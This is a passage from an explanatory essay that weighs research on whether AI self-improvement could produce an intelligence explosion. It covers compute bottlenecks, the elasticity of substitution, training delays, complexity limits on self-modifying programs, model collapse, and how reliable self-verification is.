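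On these numbers, the loop would have to strengthen by a factor of less than two. Changing two inputs easily reproduces Naam's much larger gap. One is the speedup, which respondents to a METR survey of technical workers reported as only 1.4 to 2 times. The other is labor's share of research effort. If that share is a third, roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of the cost of training models, quadrupling the output of labor raises total effort by only about 59%.

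| Speedup of researchers' work | Labor's share of research effort | The loop would have to be stronger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | all of it | 1.8 |
| 2 | all of it | 3.6 |
| 4 | one third | 5.3 |
| 2 | one third | 10.7 |

The last two rows span almost exactly Naam's range. He may have derived it differently, but the table shows how sensitive the answer is to a survey question and a budget share.

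Other reasonable changes push the result the opposite way. If AI software becomes ten times as efficient each year, r is about 2.1 and the requirement falls to roughly 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. That estimate is also an average over 16 points, and recent points may have added more. If the first eight points brought no speedup and the last eight brought all of it, each recent point added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the link from capability to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the model, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

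The disagreement is also partly about which loop to measure. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation describes the loop so far, with people doing much of the research, while Forethought's estimates of r apply after AI takes over all of it. Today's loop could be far too weak and still become strong enough later, but full automation wouldn't necessarily make it so. If experiments still made up two thirds of research effort and didn't become any cheaper, an r of 1.2 would produce a loop with a strength of only 0.4.

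Naam's figure is therefore good evidence that an explosion had not begun by September 2026. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, though he means his argument to cover that case too.

### Room for improvement

Whatever r is now, it can't stay above 1 forever. A fixed set of computers can do only so much, and as software approaches that limit, r has to fall to zero. If efficiency can double only five more times when an explosion begins, AI can become at most 32 times as efficient, however quickly those doublings happen.

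Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to be just above human level. People vary widely in ability, and humans were simply the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. They also expect that training the first AI that can automate research will take far more computation than a human brain uses in growing up. If so, a learning method as efficient as the brain's would cut that computation by several factors of ten. This is a good argument that large reductions are possible, but r could still fall below 1 before AI reaches them.

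The limits on individual parts of the work may be much closer. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of what the chip can do, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. AI may also be good at improving only some parts of training. If two steps each take half the compute and AI eliminates nearly all the compute for one of them, the total falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the step that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a period of real acceleration that ends when the easy improvements run out.

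## Whether more thinking can replace compute, experiments and waiting time

A step that AI can't improve holds back the rest of AI research only if nothing else can take its place. A company that is short of computers might compensate with more thinking, by choosing its experiments more carefully and stopping the unpromising ones early. Chollet and Lambert, who both expect limits outside intelligence to slow self-improvement, have to assume that more thinking can make up for those limits only to a limited extent.

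### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using about 5% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 0.5. If they use about 20% more, it is about 2. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

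A standard formula turns the elasticity, σ, into a prediction about research:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is the amount of useful research, K is compute for experiments and L is the amount of thinking. The halves give the two inputs equal weight. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(KL). The table shows how many times faster research goes if thinking increases and compute stays the same.

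| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute is below 1, more thinking can speed up progress only to a limit. At an elasticity of 0.71, ten years of progress would take at least 21 months on the same computers, and longer if ideas get harder to find.

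A thousandfold increase in thinking is plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a researcher a day, so this is equivalent to 20 million researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's.

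A chip can't run an AI researcher and an experiment at the same time, so companies have to divide their chips between the two. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that the company finds extra AI labor well worth the compute, but we don't know how small the share was to begin with, so we can't tell how many experiments it gave up.

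### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute in two ways. The first counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means thinking can easily replace compute. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

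Both results can come from the same facts. Suppose compute falls to a tenth of its old price relative to wages, companies respond by using 400 times as much of it per researcher, and the largest models meanwhile come to need 1,000 times as much compute. The changes in compute price and use imply an elasticity of 2.6. But an experiment on the largest models now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and companies run 40% as many per researcher as before. That is a small cut for a 100-fold rise in cost, so it implies an elasticity of only 0.2.

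The choice between the two strongly affects whether an explosion is possible on fixed compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the outcome depends on whether software returns are above 1, as in Jones's equation with AI doing all the research. If it is exactly 1, the product of software returns and labor's share of research effort has to be above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

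Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company can run is research compute divided by training compute, so their second estimate assumes that this number never changed. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

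Cunningham and colleagues cite a different figure for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. This makes the ratio of experiment compute to training compute nine to one instead of one to three. An error by the same factor in every year wouldn't affect the elasticity, because the method depends on changes over time. But the two estimates for this one year differ by a factor of 27, so there is little reason to trust that the ratio stayed constant for a decade.

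The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed that calculation, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, although the new estimate is below 1, which implies a ceiling on the pace of progress. The ceiling may matter little in practice, since an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights puts it at more than 300 times the present pace.

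Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest how companies could settle the question. In the best test, companies would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

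### Whether experiments have to be large

The two estimates differ because only the second assumes that experiments have to grow with the largest models. Chan and colleagues think the evidence for this assumption is mixed. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, but researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute will probably not be a hard limit until late in a software intelligence explosion. He is responding to critics at Epoch AI who borrowed an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from studies of labor and machinery in US manufacturing. Economists' estimates of this kind imply that the maximum pace of progress is between 2 and 100 times the present pace. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 times implausible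 and doubts any below 30 times. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

One of his reasons is that the economic studies compare situations in which the ratio of labor to machinery varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would raise the ratio of thinking to compute by a factor of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. The median guess was six times as fast. This is a small sample of guesses, but it suggests that the quality of thinking matters as well as the number of researchers.

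He also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But the company will probably use the same algorithms to train a more capable model on all its chips. If experiments have to be about as large as that training run, the company can't run any more of them than before.

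One way thinking could replace compute is by letting AI researchers learn from ever smaller experiments. If a company can predict full-scale results from models that use 1% of the compute, it can run 100 experiments with the compute needed for one at full scale. If AI researchers learn to do the same with 0.1%, the company can run 1,000. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, so the experiments have to keep shrinking relative to the largest models. That depends on how good the AI is at inferring large effects from small ones.

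Forethought also points out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. Yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a good reason to doubt that large experiments are indispensable, although the compute figure is for the whole world, and the leading companies' share may have grown.

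Even if Davidson's range is right, the gap between the research speeds implied by its two ends grows with the amount of thinking. With 1,000 times as much thinking, research goes 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. With 100,000 times as much, it goes 20 and 316 times as fast. He gives a very tentative 10–40% chance that, without more hardware, AI software could improve enough in less than a year to match a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

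### An explosion needs both capability and efficiency

The same question applies to replacing one kind of thinking with another. Jones's equation treats all research labor as interchangeable, so enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd consequence that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

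Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks can only partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, so neglecting some of them limits overall research progress.

If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, it does more of the tasks it can already do, and the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, if AI can do half the tasks, research can never go more than about 6 times as fast as it would with people alone, however efficient AI becomes. If AI can do 90%, the limit rises to about 370 times. An explosion therefore requires the share of tasks that only people can do to keep shrinking quickly.

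If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so there is less AI labor for each. Total labor doesn't grow, and progress eventually slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. Efficiency gains would increase total labor by letting the same chips run more AI researchers, much as population growth increases the number of human researchers.

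An explosion on fixed compute therefore has to meet two conditions, and far exceeding one can't make up for failing the other. Tadepalli expresses each as a return on research that has to be above 1, and calculates the efficiency return the same way as software returns. AI efficiency has recently multiplied by about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4, which gives a return of 1.07.

The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These estimates give a return of 3.45.

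To see how much these results depend on uncertain inputs, he drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges.

| Return | Central value | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

In 49% of the draws, both returns are above 1, which produces an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The central value for capability is somewhat high compared with the median across the draws, which is 2.01.

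He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the lower return in 80% of draws. The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress explode, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate range from about 9% a year, counting only improvements that help models of every size, to more than threefold a year. Using only the lowest estimate would cut the efficiency return to about 0.1.

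In the model, a system's capability limits its next improvement because the tasks it can't do put a ceiling on research. But on recent trends, capability is growing fast enough to keep raising that ceiling. A limited supply of AI labor from the available chips is a likelier cause of slow progress than a lack of intelligence, because current trends meet the compute requirement by a smaller margin.

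The returns, however, describe long-run growth. While AI does a small share of the work, the tasks that only people can do may still be the main limit. The division between capability and efficiency is also unusual. An AI that chooses experiments better than any human counts as more efficient, not more capable, because people could already do that task. So a shortage of efficiency could partly be a shortage of what most people would call intelligence.

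The model doesn't cover whether thinking can replace experiments. It includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments or for training new models. If large experiments turn out to be indispensable, even the 49% of draws that explode in the model might not do so in reality. Tadepalli also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so his model isn't suited to a world in which AI does all the research.

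Cunningham and colleagues show why training compute could matter just as much, using an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. Evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs gives some support to the idea that compute limits the gains from better algorithms. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that work best in large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that improve capability without more compute.

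### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

Waiting time is a separate obstacle, because a company can't buy more of it. In Solomonoff's example of computers that speed up their own development, which dates from 1985, nothing has to wait, and the doubling times in years add up to

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and the twentieth takes two minutes. By the thirtieth, the machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in about a tenth of a second. The forecast fails long before the series reaches infinity, because making a chip takes time no matter how fast anyone thinks.

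Ord studies this problem in general. Most models of self-improvement treat it as continuous, like water flowing into a tank, but in reality an AI finishes some work, the improved system starts running, and only then can the next round begin. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times (the lengths of the rounds) add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
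- Capability eventually passes every level as the rounds continue.

The first condition requires generation times to shrink toward zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, though it takes about 12,400 generations to pass ten years. If the second instead takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth and so on, all the generations together take less than 20 months. The second condition is much easier to meet, because the amount added each time can stay the same or even shrink slowly.

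If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, capability can't become infinite in a finite number of years, however much each round achieves. Suppose every round takes a year and squares the system's capability, which goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Capability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The average doubling time falls from twelve months in the first year to six weeks in the fourth and keeps falling, but capability is still finite at the end of every year.

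That example also shows why the theorem is only a limited argument against a fast takeoff. A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, which hardly anyone expects, but it still allows extremely fast and even accelerating growth. How much the minimum slows growth depends on its length and on how much each generation adds. The table applies different minimums to Solomonoff's series.

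| Doublings completed | No minimum | Each takes at least three months | Each takes at least a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 10 | 4.0 years | 5.3 years | 11 years |
| 20 | 4.0 years | 7.8 years | 21 years |

If each doubling takes at least three months, computers end up improving sixteenfold every year. If each takes at least a year, they end up doubling every year, which is still fast but gives society much longer to notice.

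Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He notes that the loops through which AI might improve itself vary widely in length. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, while a better method of training models could take months. An AI might rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, and probably run out of improvements soon if the rest stays the same.

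If each round improves the system by a fixed percentage, Ord expects progress to speed up while automation shortens the rounds, settle into faster exponential growth once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year without any explosion in the mathematical sense.

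### The need to retrain

Training is the most obvious reason each new generation of models would take some minimum time to produce. Chan and colleagues write that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much such time-consuming steps would slow an intelligence explosion.

Faster thinking by itself has a limited effect because it doesn't shorten training. Suppose each new model takes nine months of research followed by three months of training. If AI does the research 100 times as fast, the research takes about three days, but the whole round still takes just over three months. New models then arrive about four times as often, and speeding up the research further makes almost no difference.

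The delay matters more as progress speeds up. In a calculation that ignores such bottlenecks, Chan and colleagues find that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, less than half the length of a three-month training run. To sustain that pace, training would have to get much shorter or most of the improvement would have to come some other way.

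Forethought lists fixed compute and the months needed for training as the two main obstacles to a software explosion, but Eth and Davidson consider it plausible that AI developers could work around them. Companies can already improve a finished model by training it further on particular skills or giving it better tools. They can also shorten the training run with more efficient algorithms, though any efficiency gain they use to finish sooner isn't available for making the next model better.

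They could split the gain between shorter runs and better models. Suppose each round makes training twice as efficient, and a company divides this improvement evenly, with a factor of 1.41 going to each. Starting from three months, the runs take about 3, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the first ten take about ten months in total instead of thirty. The eleventh takes less than three days, although it is equivalent to 32 times as much training as the first. So retraining doesn't have to stop an explosion, as long as training efficiency can keep doubling in ever shorter rounds. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far this can go, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

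### Mathematics and laboratory science

If progress is limited by thinking in some fields and by experiments in others, AI should speed up the first kind more. Mathematics is the clearest case of a field limited by thinking, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can quickly check a fully formal proof.

Cunningham and colleagues expect that an acceleration could solve old puzzles in mathematics while messier fields move slowly. Models can already generate their own training data in mathematics and code, but Chan and colleagues think advances in biology may depend on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

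This contrast is inferred from how the fields work, not from measurements of how much AI speeds up each one. Laboratory science could still gain a good deal from more thinking, because a laboratory that tests the same number of hypotheses could progress faster by choosing them from a longer and better list.

Some ideas in AI research can be tested much faster than others. An agent that rewrites the code for running a model can measure within minutes whether the new version is faster, and can try thousands of versions. An agent that proposes a new design for the largest models may have to wait for an expensive training run to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with the first kind of improvement than the second. If small experiments become good enough to predict the results of large ones, more AI research will be quick to test, as mathematics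 is. If they don't, companies with millions of AI agents doing research could end up with far more ideas than they can test.

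## Whether a system can build something more capable than itself

Faster thinking would achieve little if a system could never build anything more capable than itself. The Hard Intelligence Hypothesis is the weaker claim that each gain takes more capability than the last. A stronger form of the own-level claim is that a system cannot build anything more capable than itself, or that a system below some minimum level can build only things simpler than itself.

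*Is there a model for RSI?*, a 2008 post to the mailing list SL4, lists arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI). One is that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yudkowsky mocks this kind of reasoning in *Complexity and Intelligence* with the line "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". Programmers also lose at chess to programs they wrote. But a chess program is better than its programmers at only one thing, so someone could still hold that no system can build one with greater general intelligence. People have offered several arguments for this narrower claim.

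### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann discussed this problem in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He described two ideas that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that machines can produce only things simpler than themselves, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine needs a complete description of it as well as rules for assembling it. The second is that today's organisms descend from far simpler ones.

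Von Neumann thought that whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself depends on the machine's size. By "complication" he meant a machine's "potentiality to do things", rather than how intricate it looks. Below a critical size, each machine builds something less complicated than itself, but above that size machines can build more complicated ones, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the critical size is in the millions of parts for machines made from a dozen or two kinds of simple parts. He said these ideas would remain vague until someone defined complication properly.

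John von Neumann described how a machine could reproduce if it combined three simpler machines. Machine A builds any machine from a coded description, B copies descriptions, and C operates the other two in the right order. The combination A + B + C receives a description of itself. B copies the description, A uses one copy to build a new A + B + C, and C attaches the other copy to the new machine, making it as complicated as its parent.

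The same method can produce something more complicated. If the description also includes a part D, A + B + C builds a machine with a part it doesn't have itself. A random change to the description of D passes to every later generation, but a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce.

So a builder doesn't have to be more complicated than what it builds. But something has to supply the design for D, and random changes don't reveal which designs are better. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, interprets the threshold as the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection, since crystals can copy themselves without getting more complex. Ordinary software can already copy itself and edit the copy, so the difficulty for AI is choosing edits that help, which von Neumann's construction doesn't address.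 His conjecture resembles Yudkowsky's prediction that a self-improving system will either get stuck or break through, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether a given system is above the threshold.

### Why a closed program gains almost no complexity

Another argument comes with a proof that uses algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of an object, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

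Suppose a program P₀ rewrites itself repeatedly, with no outside input and no source of true randomness. Each version then completely determines the next. Anyone who wants version n needs only the starting program, the number n, and a fixed instruction to run the process for n rounds. Writing K for complexity and c for the length of that instruction, this gives approximately

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + log₂ n + c

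The middle term is the number of binary digits in n. After a million rounds it is about 20, so the program has gained at most about 20 bits beyond the fixed constant. This limit rises to about 40 bits if the code for n also has to mark its own end. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) counts a system's development as open-ended only if the complexity of its history eventually exceeds that larger figure, 2 log₂ n. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) credits a proof of the logarithmic limit to Mahoney and infers that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

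The 2008 post contained a cruder version, in which a machine can't output a more complex machine. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc. A machine makes copies of itself, and each copy has a model number one higher than the last. The descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some descendant must be more complex. The extra complexity is only in the digits of the model number, which don't make the machine more capable.

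A system can also become more capable with almost no gain in complexity. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go starting with only the rules and a learning method. If its random choices came from a pseudorandom generator with a known starting value, anyone could reproduce the trained system from the original code, that value and the number of training steps. Although the trained system would win every game against the untrained one, it is hardly more complex by this measure.

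In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and eventually builds a civilization spanning galaxies. The whole civilization has a complexity of at most about 400 bits, far less than that of a single human brain. Adding random bits to a mind would increase its complexity without making it better at anything.

Computing time matters too. A universal program can run any other program it receives as data, however complex, so in principle it can do anything its most capable descendant can. But *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a real machine can run much faster than a simulation of it. A system that finds a way to do in a day what used to take it a century has improved in the sense that matters for takeoff, even if its complexity is the same.

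Yudkowsky accepts that closed systems have limits. For example, no program can correctly predict for every program whether it will eventually stop. He imagines a civilization that couldn't answer this question for all machines with 100 internal states, and he thinks a mind without senses couldn't get beyond that civilization's mathematics. This limit is far too high to slow a takeoff.

The logarithmic limit does apply to facts about the world that a system can't deduce from the information it already has. A program can't work out how a particular coin landed, or how a new chip will behave if its design leaves that open. This limit is close to Benthall's point that better data has to come from the environment. It restricts what a closed system can know, rather than how well it can use what it knows, and AI systems that run experiments aren't closed.

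### Training on its own output

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, applies similar reasoning to language models. A language model learns which text is likely, so each model represents a probability distribution. Suppose its successor trains on a mixture, with a share α of outside material and the rest written by the current model:

training mixture = α × outside distribution + (1 − α) × model's own distribution

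If α is zero, a perfect learner reproduces the current model exactly, so nothing improves. A real learner does worse, because it learns from only a finite sample. If the model produces some kind of sentence 0.1% of the time, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. A learner that only imitates the sample then loses that kind of sentence, and later models can't get it back. Over many rounds the output becomes less varied, which researchers call model collapse.

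An earlier version of the paper said that collapse follows whenever α, the outside share, falls toward zero, as it would in a system that depended less and less on people. Zenil has since withdrawn the claim that the share must stay above zero. For a perfect learner, each round multiplies the difference between the model and the outside distribution by 1 − α. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original difference remains after 99 rounds, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half the difference always remains. Whether the difference shrinks to zero therefore depends on how quickly the share falls. Finite samples add errors in each round, but larger samples make those errors smaller.

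Zenil also tested the difference between agreeing with oneself and being right. The test used 11,250 simple rules for generating sequences of zeros and ones, 48 of which served as targets. The learner saw the first eight digits of a target sequence, trained for 14 rounds under one of three conditions, and then had to predict 64 further digits. Guessing would get about half of them right.

| Where each new digit came from | Accuracy | Exact rule found | Average rounds to find it |
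|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% | – |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% | 7.25 |
| The true sequence, at the position the learner was least sure of | 100% | 100% | 5.04 |

In all three conditions, the learner's rule fitted every digit it had accepted, so the learner couldn't have noticed that the first method was failing without outside information.

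This failure is unsurprising because eight binary digits can distinguish at most 256 cases, so an average of about 44 of the 11,250 rules fit each case. A learner can't use self-agreement to choose among them. If it instead asks about the most uncertain digit, each answer can rule out up to half of the remaining candidates. It therefore needs five or six answers to get from 44 rules to one, close to the 5.04 rounds in the test.

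Another of Zenil's experiments shows how much a learner can gain by thinking more about the same evidence. Every method started with the same 16 digits. A small neural network trained to predict the next digit got 54% of the following digits right, while the best method that searched through possible rules got 75%. Its advantage was a list of candidate rules that included the correct one, which a scientist usually doesn't have.

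Zenil's result therefore applies to systems that imitate their own output without testing it. He counts simulators, environments and independent verifiers as outside signals, so the collapse he describes doesn't apply to a model that writes code and learns from whether the code runs. He thinks this exception is narrow, because open-ended fields such as language have no perfect verifier and a learned verifier can fail in the same way as the model. On this view, how well a system can improve itself depends on how reliably something can check its work.

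### The introspection threshold

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) revive von Neumann's idea of a minimum level. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate its own workings, a requirement they call the introspection threshold.

Zhang and colleagues start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation. For any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. A program can therefore work on its own source code without anyone supplying a copy. The transformation Zhang and colleagues choose simulates the program for a limited time, scores the result, and edits the code to raise the score. The theorem then guarantees that some program does all this to itself and outputs a successor.

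They prove that such a program can eventually reach any other program through a series of edits. They also prove a partial converse, that a finite, self-contained program able to deliberately modify every part of itself must contain a description of itself and an interpreter to carry it out, much as von Neumann's machines do.

Neither proof shows that the edits improve the program. Zhang and colleagues show that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, and they say actual progress depends on how the program scores and edits itself. The threshold concerns what a program can change, and it explains little about how the program would find changes worth making.

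Zhang and colleagues think current language models have only "quasi-introspection". A model has no established way to read or control its own weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and there are far too many of them to fit in the text it can process at once. When its output expresses uncertainty, it may just be repeating how people talk about uncertainty. The evidence they review is mixed. One study found that a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on examples of that behavior. Another tested 21 models' grammar judgments and found no sign that the models had special access to their own workings.

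The conjecture depends heavily on the requirement that a self-contained system can modify all of itself. AI research doesn't usually work that way. A model could write a better training program for its successor without being able to simulate its own weights, just as human researchers have built better and better models without understanding their own brains. The successor would still be more capable, and it could then build the next model. So an intelligence explosion may not require reaching the threshold, even if complete self-modification does.

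### When checking is easier than finding

Testing a more intelligent agent is often easier than producing one, but the claim in the 2008 post treats the two as equally difficult. Finding the two prime factors of 1,022,117 by hand takes a long time, while confirming that 1,009 × 1,013 gives that number takes under a minute. A completed sudoku, a formal proof and a program with a good set of tests are also much easier to check than to produce.

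A system can learn from its own attempts if a reliable checker can identify the correct ones. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 10% of its attempts. If it tries a problem 50 times, it has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one correct answer, which the checker can pick out. Training on these correct answers makes the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt, and can also help it solve harder problems. If the training raises its success rate on those from 0.1% to 1%, its chance of getting at least one correct answer in 50 tries rises from 5% to 39%.

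Several methods train a model on its own output. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on selected results. In Absolute Zero, a later method, the model also invents its own problems and runs code to check the answers.

The loop is much weaker if the checker makes mistakes. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are correct, assuming that the checker accepts every correct answer.

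| Chance that an attempt is correct | Checker accepts no wrong answers | Accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 1% |

A checker that is good enough for problems the model already solves fairly often is nearly useless for problems the model hardly ever solves, and the model would have to learn from those harder problems to get beyond its present level. If the model checks its own answers, its ability as a checker limits its next improvement. This is a reasonable version of the own-level claim.

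Early experiments on self-checking were discouraging. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review and correct their own reasoning without telling them whether their answers were right. GPT-4 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed mistakes, so its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two.

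In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues measured how much models can improve by judging their own answers. They had models generate many answers, score them, and favor the ones with the best scores. They called the resulting gain in accuracy the generation-verification gap. Relative to the room left for improvement, the gap grew with the computation used to train the model, so larger models could learn more from their own judgment. But there was almost no gap on factual questions, where a model that doesn't know an answer usually can't recognize it either. On sudoku, only the largest models gained anything, although checking a sudoku is easy in principle. When the researchers repeated the process, the gains ran out after two or three rounds.

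*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks checking methods by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. Self-improvement was stronger where the checking was more reliable. Nearly all the new systems for revising answers that the survey covers rely on some outside signal, such as running code or looking up facts, which Chen and colleagues call a "retreat from autonomy that improved reliability." They also describe a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, in which self-revision mostly improved style and fluency and had much less effect on faithfulness to the original.

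Chen and colleagues point out that choosing which problems are worth working on is a separate difficulty. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is useful.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it more consistent. In this method, a model attempts mathematics or programming problems, its answers are checked, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

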